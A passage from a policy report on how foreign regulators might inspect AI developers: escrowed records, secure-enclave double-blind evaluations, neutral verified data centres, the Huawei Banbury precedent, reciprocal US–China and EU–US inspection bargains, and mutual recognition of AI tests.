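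The best answer to an American objection is that the United States also inspects foreign companies. Its officials inspect Indian drug factories and Chinese auditors because those companies want American customers or investors. A European regulator that sets conditions for selling a model in Europe is applying the same principle. American decisions about AI also affect foreigners. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June, European and British customers lost two models and had no say in the decision.

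That answer covers models on sale in the regulator's country, and probably models that have caused damage there. It does not give Europe good grounds for directing research in California that has had no effect on Europeans. The danger that such research might harm them is a reason to ask for information, but almost any country could give the same reason for almost any powerful model. The answer also does not help with the queue of 30 governments, which would have to share inspections or rely on one another's results.

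The US government might offer its own tests as a substitute for foreign inspections. Other countries would accept these more readily if they knew how the US tests models and what happens when a model fails. But according to Ruberry, the administration has kept its framework for AI security largely out of public view. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes American policy as volatile and criticises its turn towards "ad hoc government control".

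Home governments also suspect that foreign regulators choose their targets for political or commercial reasons. Governments can target their own companies for such reasons too. Some observers thought Commerce had singled out Anthropic in June, because the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. A foreign regulator has an additional motive, since burdening an American developer may help a European one.

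A regulator can answer a charge of bias by publishing its criteria in advance, applying the same tests to domestic companies and choosing some inspections at random. But with so few developers, even a fair choice can look biased. Suppose ten companies fall under a law and eight of them are foreign. If the regulator draws four at random, all four will be foreign one time in three. Even if the regulator shows the public how it made the draw, a home government that already believes its companies are being targeted might not be persuaded.

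## Escrow, secure computers and neutral sites

Developers and their governments often object more to an inspector seeing their secrets than to the regulator learning the result of the inspection. Three designs are meant to give the regulator the result without revealing the secrets. A developer can put records or model weights in escrow, sealed with a third party who opens them only under agreed conditions. It can also let the regulator run tests inside a secure computer that releases only the result. Alternatively, two governments can build a data centre that both have checked and neither controls.

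| | Escrow | Secure computer | Mutually verified data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can unlock the secret | Several key-holders acting together | Nobody, if the chip works as its maker promises | Neither government |
| What the regulator gets | The sealed files, after an agreed trigger | A test result, sometimes with the model's answers | A finding on whether the developer kept to agreed rules |
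| What a hostile state might attack | The storage site or the key-holders | The chip maker's keys or the machine itself | The chips before delivery, or the building |
| Main cost | Guarding the deposit | Reviewing and agreeing on the software | Building, inspecting and guarding the site |
| Has anyone built it? | Yes for business software; no known case for a leading AI model | Yes, for small tests | No |

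The best precedent for this kind of access involved a Chinese company and the British government, and it predates all the AI proposals.

### How Britain read Huawei's code

In November 2010 Huawei, which makes equipment for telephone and internet networks, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff needed the security clearance that Britain requires of its own intelligence officers, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had the final say on which products they examined. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the work. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, could settle any disagreement. The British government paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

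The staff could read Huawei's source code (the instructions its programmers write) and test its equipment on copies of British networks. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), Huawei approved the centre's new building as secure enough to hold all its source code. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. That year they completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems. They normally told the NCSC, the phone companies and Huawei about problems at the same time, but in rare cases they could delay giving Huawei the full details until Britain had dealt with the danger.

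Reading source code is useful only if the network equipment runs the same code. The equipment runs a binary, a machine-readable version that a program called a compiler produces from the source. The reviewers therefore wanted to compile the source themselves and compare the result with the binary Huawei had supplied.

The reviewers first tried this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the code. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017. The reviewers then discovered that Huawei's own process for building its software was chaotic. The build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some tools could produce different binaries from the same source, depending on the machine's settings. Components with identical version numbers differed significantly. When the reviewers finally matched one product,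 no British phone company could use that version. The centre had described many of these faults in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time.

By the end of 2019 the reviewers had matched eight builds, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020*. The NCSC still doubted that this would last, because each match required a special project. British phone companies were also using five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station, so the centre had to examine each one. It had no evidence that other countries used the same versions, so it could not rely on foreign reviews.

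A match proves only that the reviewers read the right code. Much of the code was bad, and the board could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks. The NCSC did not think that the Chinese state had caused the defects. The centre succeeded in one sense, because British officials learned in detail how poor Huawei's engineering was. But this took years, even with a company that badly wanted to sell in Britain.

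The United States, a third country, then disrupted the arrangement. In 2019 it put Huawei and later its British subsidiary, which included the centre, on the Entity List, and this delayed some of the centre's testing tools. Huawei moved the centre into a separate company in November 2020 to escape the restrictions, according to the board's *Annual Report 2021*. In the same report, the board complained that a contractual matter had limited which products the NCSC could choose to examine. By then, tighter American rules had forced Huawei to change its components, and the NCSC feared that it could no longer vouch for some products. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* confirms a 2027 deadline for removing Huawei from 5G networks. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government has since closed the oversight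 board.

Some of this work would be easier at an AI version of the Banbury centre. Staff could compare fingerprints of a model's weights to see at once whether two copies are identical, without compiling anything. But nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code, so the staff would have to test the model instead. They would also need to check the filters and other software around it, which a developer may change every week, and they could have the same trouble with that software as the Huawei reviewers did.

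### Microsoft's and Kaspersky's viewing rooms

Some software companies offer governments a cheaper form of access. Microsoft has let governments examine Windows source code since 2003 and later opened viewing centres in several cities, including Brussels, Singapore and Beijing. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened one in Zurich in 2018, after the US government banned its products from federal computers. Visitors read the code on the company's machines and cannot take copies. Kaspersky also offers to compile the code in front of them so they can compare the result with the product on sale.

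The company controls the room, and visitors have time to read only a small part of the code. Windows, for example, has roughly 50 million lines, which would take one person about 50 years of full-time work to read at 500 lines an hour. A visitor with a specific suspicion can still learn something, but a visit provides little general reassurance about the code.

Kaspersky's openness did not satisfy the United States, which banned sales of its software in 2024. American officials feared that the Russian government could force the company to misuse its access to customers' computers, for example through an update. Reviewing existing code cannot rule that out. An AI regulator would have a similar problem with a developer that can quickly replace its model after an inspection.

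### Sealing records and weights

Businesses that depend on a small supplier's software often ask it to leave the source code with an escrow firm, which hands the code over if the supplier goes bankrupt. A regulator and a foreign developer could adapt the arrangement as follows:

1. They agree on what the developer will deposit, such as training logs, test results and release decisions, and on the triggers for opening it, such as a serious incident or a court order.
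2. The developer encrypts the files, leaves them with the escrow agent, and sends the regulator their fingerprints.
3. The developer splits the key among five holders, for example itself, the regulator, the home government, the agent and a retired judge. Any three can rebuild the key, while two learn nothing from their pieces.
4. If a trigger occurs, three holders combine their pieces, and the inspector reads the relevant files at the agent's premises.

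Splitting the key protects the deposit well against ordinary thieves. If each holder has a 2% chance of having its piece stolen in a year, the chance that a thief collects at least three is about one in 13,000. A state might do better by bribing or pressuring several holders, or by waiting until they rebuild the key and attacking the computer they use. Any three holders can also block an opening by refusing, so the regulator has a stake in who they are. If the developer, its government and the agent are all American, a European regulator may never see the files.

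An escrow agent that holds only encrypted files cannot tell whether anything is missing. Commercial escrow firms offer to check a deposit before sealing it, for instance by compiling the code. Huawei's incomplete deliveries before 2017 show why an escrow agent for AI should do the same. To check model weights, the agent could run the model and compare its answers with those of the public service, but it would then briefly hold a usable copy.

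Escrow mainly preserves evidence. If a developer deletes its logs after an accident, a sealed copy still exists elsewhere, and investigators can test the exact version of the model that caused the damage. But nobody looks at the deposit until something triggers its opening, so escrow does little to prevent accidents.

Escrowed weights are useful to a regulator because they are a complete, working model that the developer cannot alter, but a complete model is also worth stealing. Nevo and colleagues, in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), judged that no company could yet protect weights against the most capable states, and a small escrow firm is unlikely to do better. Developers could instead keep the encrypted weights themselves and deposit only the fingerprint. This gives thieves nothing new to steal, but a developer could then destroy the file and accept the penalty. For most purposes,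 a regulator should ask for sealed records and leave the weights with the developer.

### Tests inside a secure computer

Whoever opens an escrow deposit still sees the secret. A secure computer, also called an enclave, is meant to use the secret without showing it to anyone. It keeps its memory encrypted, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read it.

The chip's maker burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a key for signing statements. The maker publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, it fingerprints the software it has loaded and signs the result, producing a statement called an attestation. Before sending any questions to a machine in California, a regulator in Brussels can check that the fingerprint in the attestation matches that of the software the regulator has approved.

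Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and a tester can use such a machine:

1. One of them rents the machine. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
2. Both check the attestation.
3. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester uploads its questions and scoring code, all through encrypted connections.
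4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, but a program checks that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the machine.
5. When both approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down. The temporary key to its memory disappears.

Limiting the output also limits what a dishonest tester can steal. A score from 0 to 1,000 can carry about 10 bits of information. A two-terabyte model contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so stealing the weights through such scores would take more than a trillion tests. A few scores could still reveal a short secret, such as one important setting, and full written answers carry far more information than a score.

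### What the trials achieved

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for this purpose, ran a first trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and AISI. They used the old GPT-2 model and five rows of a biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the transfer and computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds of the 28-minute process, and that the people involved spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

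The next year, a Cambridge team ran a larger test, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025, *Attestable Audits*). Their enclave had no AI chip, so it was very slow. Processing 100,000 tokens cost about 48 times as much as on an ordinary AI chip ($5.80 against $0.12). The compressed model also scored 51% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 59% for the full version, so the enclave was not testing quite the same model.

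In their design, the enclave publishes a signed statement linking the test result to a fingerprint of the weights. If the developer also serves customers from enclaves, a customer or regulator can check that the public service uses the tested model. Later trials could copy this feature.

Google ran the first trial with real secrets on both sides and announced it in August 2026. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, running on a single Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested it with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks. The prompts covered topics such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical and biological weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute did a separate test on harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class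 AI model* states that Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and that the testers could not see the weights.

The trial showed that a foreign government body can test an American company's private model without revealing its questions. It produced little public evidence about the model, because Trask and colleagues don't report the scores or the number of prompts. They put the extra computation at less than 5%, a figure from Nvidia. As in 2024, legal agreements and code review took most of the effort.

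The protection was also weaker than the phrase "cryptographically verify" might suggest. Google used that phrase in its announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the testers could not inspect all of Google's code and that AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not rebuild part of the system software to confirm its fingerprint, and the reviewers in Banbury had a similar problem with Huawei's software. Google also owned the model, supplied the cloud computer and ran the service that verified the attestation. A regulator that suspected Google of cheating would want someone else to supply the computer and run the verification service.

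Larger models will be harder to test this way. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them to hold its weights. The chips must exchange data constantly, and the timing of those exchanges could reveal something about the model's design. Tests of hacking agents need a simulated network, which would have to run inside the protected system too.

The US government is interested in the method. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research on testing models when the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes future chips that could also prove a developer ran certain tests at regular intervals during training.

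### Could a state break the enclave?

An attacker with physical access to a server can defeat its enclave without help from the cloud company or the chip maker, although Trask and colleagues argue that the two would have to collude. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. They attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted keys that let them forge attestations for Intel and AMD enclaves. They also undermined the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. A state could do the same to a server in a building it controlled.

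A state might also pressure the chip maker. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a Chinese developer has good reason not to trust their chips with its weights. A European regulator might have the same worry about its test questions, though it has less to lose.

Running the same test on several makers' enclaves gives the regulator a more reliable result but increases the risk that the developer's weights will be stolen, as Schnabl and colleagues point out. Suppose there are three makes, each with a 5% chance of having a secret weakness that an attacker knows. The attacker needs all three weaknesses to forge matching results, and the chance of having them is about one in 8,000. But one weakness is enough to steal the model, and the chance of having at least one rises from 5% with one make to about 14% with three.

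### A data centre that both sides have checked

Governments that do not trust each other's machines could build one together. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a neutral data centre that the parties jointly build, maintain and secure. It would check work done elsewhere:

1. While a developer trains or runs a model in its own data centre, trusted equipment there fingerprints the code, data and weights.
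2. The developer later sends encrypted copies to the neutral centre, which confirms that they match the fingerprints.
3. The other government sends its own secret tests.
4. The centre runs the tests and tells both sides only whether the work followed the agreed rules.

The fingerprints could come from security features that some AI chips already have, or from new devices attached to the network between the chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install the new devices in as little as several months of concentrated work. Both governments could watch the devices being made in an older, simpler chip factory. Adding new features to the AI chips themselves would take several years, and nobody can fully check a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

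The centre's main technical weakness against a state is that a government could secretly alter the chips before delivery and might then read everything they processed. If security features and network devices were used together, a cheat would have to fool two independent systems. The two sides would also have to inspect the equipment in the developer's own data centre and then monitor it continuously, so the proposal would still need inspectors abroad.

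Nobody has built such a centre, and Harack and colleagues say a realistic plan for one still needs research. They expect that governments could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort. The chips may not be the most expensive part. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, 1,000 chips would cost about $17.5 million a year, and could repeat the ten-chip-day piece of training described above in about 15 minutes without showing the developer's methods to the inspector. Guards, joint inspections and special equipment would cost extra, and no government has yet published a budget.

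### Which country could be the host?

Attestation by a building's computers can't stop the host country's police from entering it, so the host would have to promise not to enter or seize anything, as countries do for embassies. Estonia already has such an agreement with Luxembourg, where it keeps copies of important government databases in a data centre that Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without permission. The neutral centre should also erase every model after testing it, so a host that broke its promise would find little to take.

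Switzerland is an obvious candidate, but its neutrality does not guarantee security. For decades the Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it and rigged some of its products. Singapore has good relations with both the United States and China, and its safety institute has taken part in a real trial. But the United States controls exports of advanced chips to Singapore, so it could stop a centre there from opening or expanding.

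When a European regulator wants to test a Californian model, the United States may be the best place for the secure computer. The weights would stay in the country, which avoids the question of whether they need an export licence, and the regulator could send encrypted questions and check the attestation from Brussels. But the developer or its government would have physical access to the machine, which is all that the TEE.fail attack requires. The regulator would need a guard or a camera beside the server, so it would still need permission from the United States.

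## Reciprocity: what each side would have to accept in return

Inspection through a secure computer or a neutral data centre still needs the home government's consent, and that government will want something in exchange. The United States and China could let each other's regulators inspect, because each has leading AI developers that the other wants to inspect. Most other countries have few such companies or none, so they would have to offer something else, such as customers, testing skill or help with tracking chips.

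### Two possible bargains

No government has proposed the terms in the table. They illustrate what negotiators would have to settle and how much the answers depend on who is negotiating.

| | United States and China | EU and United States |
|---|---|---|
| What each side offers | Access to its own developers | The EU: one inspection team in place of several, and access to European developers. The US: visas, and permission for developers to show their records |
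| Sites covered | Head offices, and all data centres above an agreed size | Head offices of developers that sell in the other's market |
| Visits | Resident inspectors at head offices; visits to 30% of data centres a year | One a year to each developer, plus one after a serious incident |
| Notice | None for residents; 24 hours at data centres | 30 days, or 72 hours after an incident |
| Refusing an inspector | Up to a fifth of the other side's list, but never after it has announced a visit | Either government may object to a person, and the other then names a replacement |

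New START gave each side the same number of visits, which was fair because the two nuclear forces were similar in size. Equal numbers could be unfair for AI. Suppose one country declares 20 large data centres and the other declares 60. Twelve visits a year to each country, all to different sites, would cover 60% of the first country's data centres but 20% of the second's. A rule of 30% for both would mean 6 visits to the first country and 18 to the second. The second country might complain, but each side would have the same chance of finding a violation at any given site.

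A government can weaken an inspection by rejecting the best inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several experienced IAEA inspectors, about a third of the agency's core group for the country. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits this tactic. A member state has 30 days to reject a proposed inspector, but it cannot remove a listed inspector from the team once it has received notice of an inspection. An AI agreement could also cap the number of rejections. If the cap were one-fifth of a list of 60, the host could still reject 12, probably the 12 it feared most, so each side would need to list many good inspectors. Both governments should issue visas as soon as they accept the list, since a dispute over visas and travel helped end the New START inspections.

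The EU has less to trade. It has far fewer important AI developers than the US, and it already uses its market as leverage through the AI Act, so it would need to offer Washington something more. One possibility is a single team that inspects on behalf of the EU and other willing countries, which would spare American developers separate visits from each. The EU would also have to let American officials inspect European developers such as Mistral, in Paris. European law can obstruct this too. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign order to hand over personal data is generally enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. An inspection agreement could provide that basis.

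Britain mainly offers AISI's skill at finding weaknesses in models. The offer will become less valuable if American testers can do the same work.

Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines could threaten to cut off supplies, but this would hurt their own companies and anger both Washington and Beijing. Sharing their companies' sales records would be a more attractive offer. To check whether a country has declared all its chips, inspectors need to know how many it bought, and companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands hold much of that information. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that checks developed for export controls could later help to monitor an international AI agreement. In return for the records, the supplying countries could ask to see the inspectors' findings. Taiwan would probably have to act through its companies, because Beijing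 does not recognise it as a state.

The United States could offer China better chips in return for access, but China may not want them enough to agree. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

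### Whole-Lab Inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, August 2026) argues that the United States and China could slow AI development together by placing inspectors inside each other's laboratories. This proposal, called Whole-Lab Inspection, would go much further than the terms above.

The inspectors would have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing. They could also walk through offices and data centres, question employees and use AI agents to search the records. They would see roughly as much as the company's head of security.

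This access would let regulators check compliance with rules that they can't check by counting chips. To enforce a ban on AI systems that design their own successors, they could look at the jobs using the most computing power and ask what each was for. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision. They could also measure how much a model improved during the later stages of training, and examine the training data to see whether the company was teaching it permitted skills, such as medicine, or forbidden ones.

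Whole-Lab Inspection lets inspectors see AI companies' secrets, so it does not need equipment that can check compliance without exposing them. Sceptics think a deal must wait for such equipment, and that a hostile state must be unable to defeat it. AI companies already log their experiments, and the essay states that most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. The companies would mainly have to let inspectors read these records.

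The claim that no new technology is needed is convincing for starting inspections, but not for catching a government that helps its companies cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable", though it needs a lot of staff. It also cites Brundage and colleagues, who consider the highest level of their auditing framework not yet feasible. That level combines short-notice visits with continuous monitoring for deliberate deception. Inspectors who rely on a company's logs have to trust the software that produced them, and a state could help the company alter that software.

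Staffing would be demanding but possible. About thirty Americans watched one Soviet missile factory under the INF Treaty. At the same rate, monitoring five developers would take 150 resident inspectors from each side, more than half as many as the IAEA had for the whole world in 2021. These resident inspectors would need to understand AI research and read the other country's language.

The largest obstacle is that inspectors would see each side's secrets. The essay argues that states can steal these anyway, because employees change jobs and share breakthroughs on internal chat, and spies can bribe staff or hack the network. But the US government still thinks it has secrets to protect. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) describes White House measures in April against Chinese developers that extract abilities from American models. Theft is also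 slow and incomplete, whereas a resident inspector could read the whole codebase in the first week. The country with the better methods, at present probably the United States, would lose more from reciprocal inspections. Both governments would also have to permit disclosures that their export and data laws can block.

The essay compares its plan to the nuclear inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads. Those inspectors looked at covered objects and never saw how a warhead worked. Whole-Lab Inspection would show inspectors the AI equivalent of a warhead's design, so the nuclear precedent supports much more limited access.

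According to the essay, the plan does not depend on trust, because reckless development in either country threatens both. If one side withdrew, the other could still slow it down by restricting chip supplies, poisoning training data or attacking chips with malicious software. This fallback makes the inspections harder to accept, because the host government would know that an inspector who had spent months studying a laboratory's network and data would be ideally placed to plan such an attack.

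Inspectors inside known laboratories could also miss a secret one. The essay proposes having chipmakers hand over their production and sales records, and comparing these with the chips each country has declared. Satellite images and electricity use would provide a further check. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which reviews such methods, is more cautious. It notes that the evidence that a hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips can be detected comes from one analysis, and that researchers have not studied active concealment enough. It also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

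The two governments might accept narrower inspections sooner. Inspectors could see records of chip use, safety tests and incidents, but not the training code. They could check how much computing went into declared training runs and whether managers acted on warnings. The governments would have to give up most of the detailed rules about what a model may learn.

### The other party's inspectors, or an international body's?

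Whole-Lab Inspection assumes that each country sends its own people, as the United States and Russia did. To see how common this arrangement is, *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counted 99 checking mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements, using the same Uppsala database as the study of inspection strictness described earlier.

The parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements. In agreements among many parties, the parties did the checking under 53% of the mechanisms, a body the treaty created did it under 26%, and an existing outside body did it under 21%. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments start with two-party oversight of laboratories while preparing for an international inspectorate.

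The count is good evidence that two rivals can agree to inspect each other without an international body. It is not evidence that their inspections work better, because the researchers counted mechanisms by who inspects, not by what the inspectors found. The 61 mechanisms were also not all decided independently, since one treaty can contain several, and the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia copied many procedures from one treaty to the next. Those two countries also had large intelligence services and strong reasons to watch each other, which Kenya or Portugal would not have in an agreement with the United States.

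International bodies ran only 21% of all mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 for challenging a suspected violator. Governments may prefer a neutral body when an accusation is involved, but 13 mechanisms are too few to be sure. These figures also count formal powers whether or not they have been used, and states have never used the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

If the United States and China inspected each other, each country's secrets would reach only one rival. An international team might include citizens of a dozen countries, any of whom could pass on what they saw. But if American inspectors found that a Chinese company had cheated, few governments that did not already trust the United States would believe them. Countries without AI laboratories would also have no part in the inspections and might never see the results.

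Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency in 1991 to check each other's nuclear material. The agency sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants, and the IAEA also carries out its own checks. Under a similar AI agreement, American and Chinese inspectors could inspect each other's AI developers, while a small international staff confirmed that they had followed the agreed procedure. The international staff could then report to other governments without having read any code.

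### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China are talking about AI, but not about inspections. They agreed in May to start new talks and held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). During President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold regular talks and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House did not define "incident", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

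Bessent went a little further on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week later it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

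Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side can verify this from outside, and Bessent mentioned no plan to do so. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports a broader agreement on safety than Bessent described. Trump told the other leaders at APEC that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

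Even if they wanted inspections, neither the US nor China has an obvious body to run them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds that no institution in either country has both the skill to test models and authority over national security. In Washington, at least nine agencies and offices have some role. But there is interest in preparing the methods. The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026) describes a draft spending bill that sought "verification approaches for potential international agreements". The think tank IFP recommends using the talks with China to prepare such measures.

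Other governments have made broader promises. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents and ways to shut models down. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the text has no means of enforcement. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

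The Paris Call therefore gives no regulator a right to inspect anyone, and the two governments whose consent matters most are not part of it. A regulator could still use it to ask OpenAI or Anthropic why outside testing was not "appropriate" for a particular model. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Britain will need to persuade the US government, which has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

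On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Guterres cannot create an inspectorate, and American opposition makes one very unlikely within a year. The UN's existing scientific panel on AI assesses research and has no power to enter laboratories.

### Is mutual recognition of AI tests near?

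If governments accepted each other's tests, a developer would not have to let each of them inspect it. The most relevant work comes from an international network of government AI institutes, which nine countries and the EU founded in November 2024. The United States is a member, but China is not. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents. The exercises helped the institutes learn how choices such as the wording of a question or the number of attempts affect the results, but they did not produce a certificate that any regulator had to accept.

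Mutual recognition already works for products with agreed technical limits. A laboratory in one country can measure a phone's radio signals against another country's published limits, and the other country accepts the result. Governments can also stop accepting these results. Caixin's *U.S. Moves to Block Chinese Labs From Certifying Electronics* (2026) reports an American proposal to reject tests from laboratories in China and other countries that have no recognition agreement or similar trade deal with the United States.

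AI has no agreed limits of this kind, and small differences in method can change the verdict. Suppose two institutes both fail a model if it completes a simulated attack in at least half of its attempts, and the model's true success rate is 45%. If each institute makes ten attempts, they will reach opposite verdicts about half the time. With 100 attempts each, they will still disagree about 30% of the time. The institutes would need to agree on the task, the computing budget, the number of attempts and how to treat a borderline result.

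Countries also test for different things. Carvao explains in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that China requires security assessments of public chatbots that could influence opinion or mobilise people, under a system closely tied to censorship. American proposals concentrate on national security, cybersecurity and safety. The United States could not learn from a Chinese approval whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, and Chinese censors would not be satisfied with an American approval.

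The United States and China are therefore not close to mutual recognition. They could start by separately testing the same downloadable model and comparing results, which would expose no secrets and show each side how the other runs its tests.

Britain, the United States and a few other members of the network are much closer to accepting each other's test results. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI have already published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, and they could soon rely on each other for particular tests, such as tests of hacking ability. Full recognition would mean the EU's AI Office accepting an American report in place of its own evaluation. The two sides would need a common standard, checks on each other's competence, permission to exchange confidential results, and proof that the version tested was the one on sale. Medicine regulators took about five years to do the equivalent,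 even with detailed manufacturing rules to work from.
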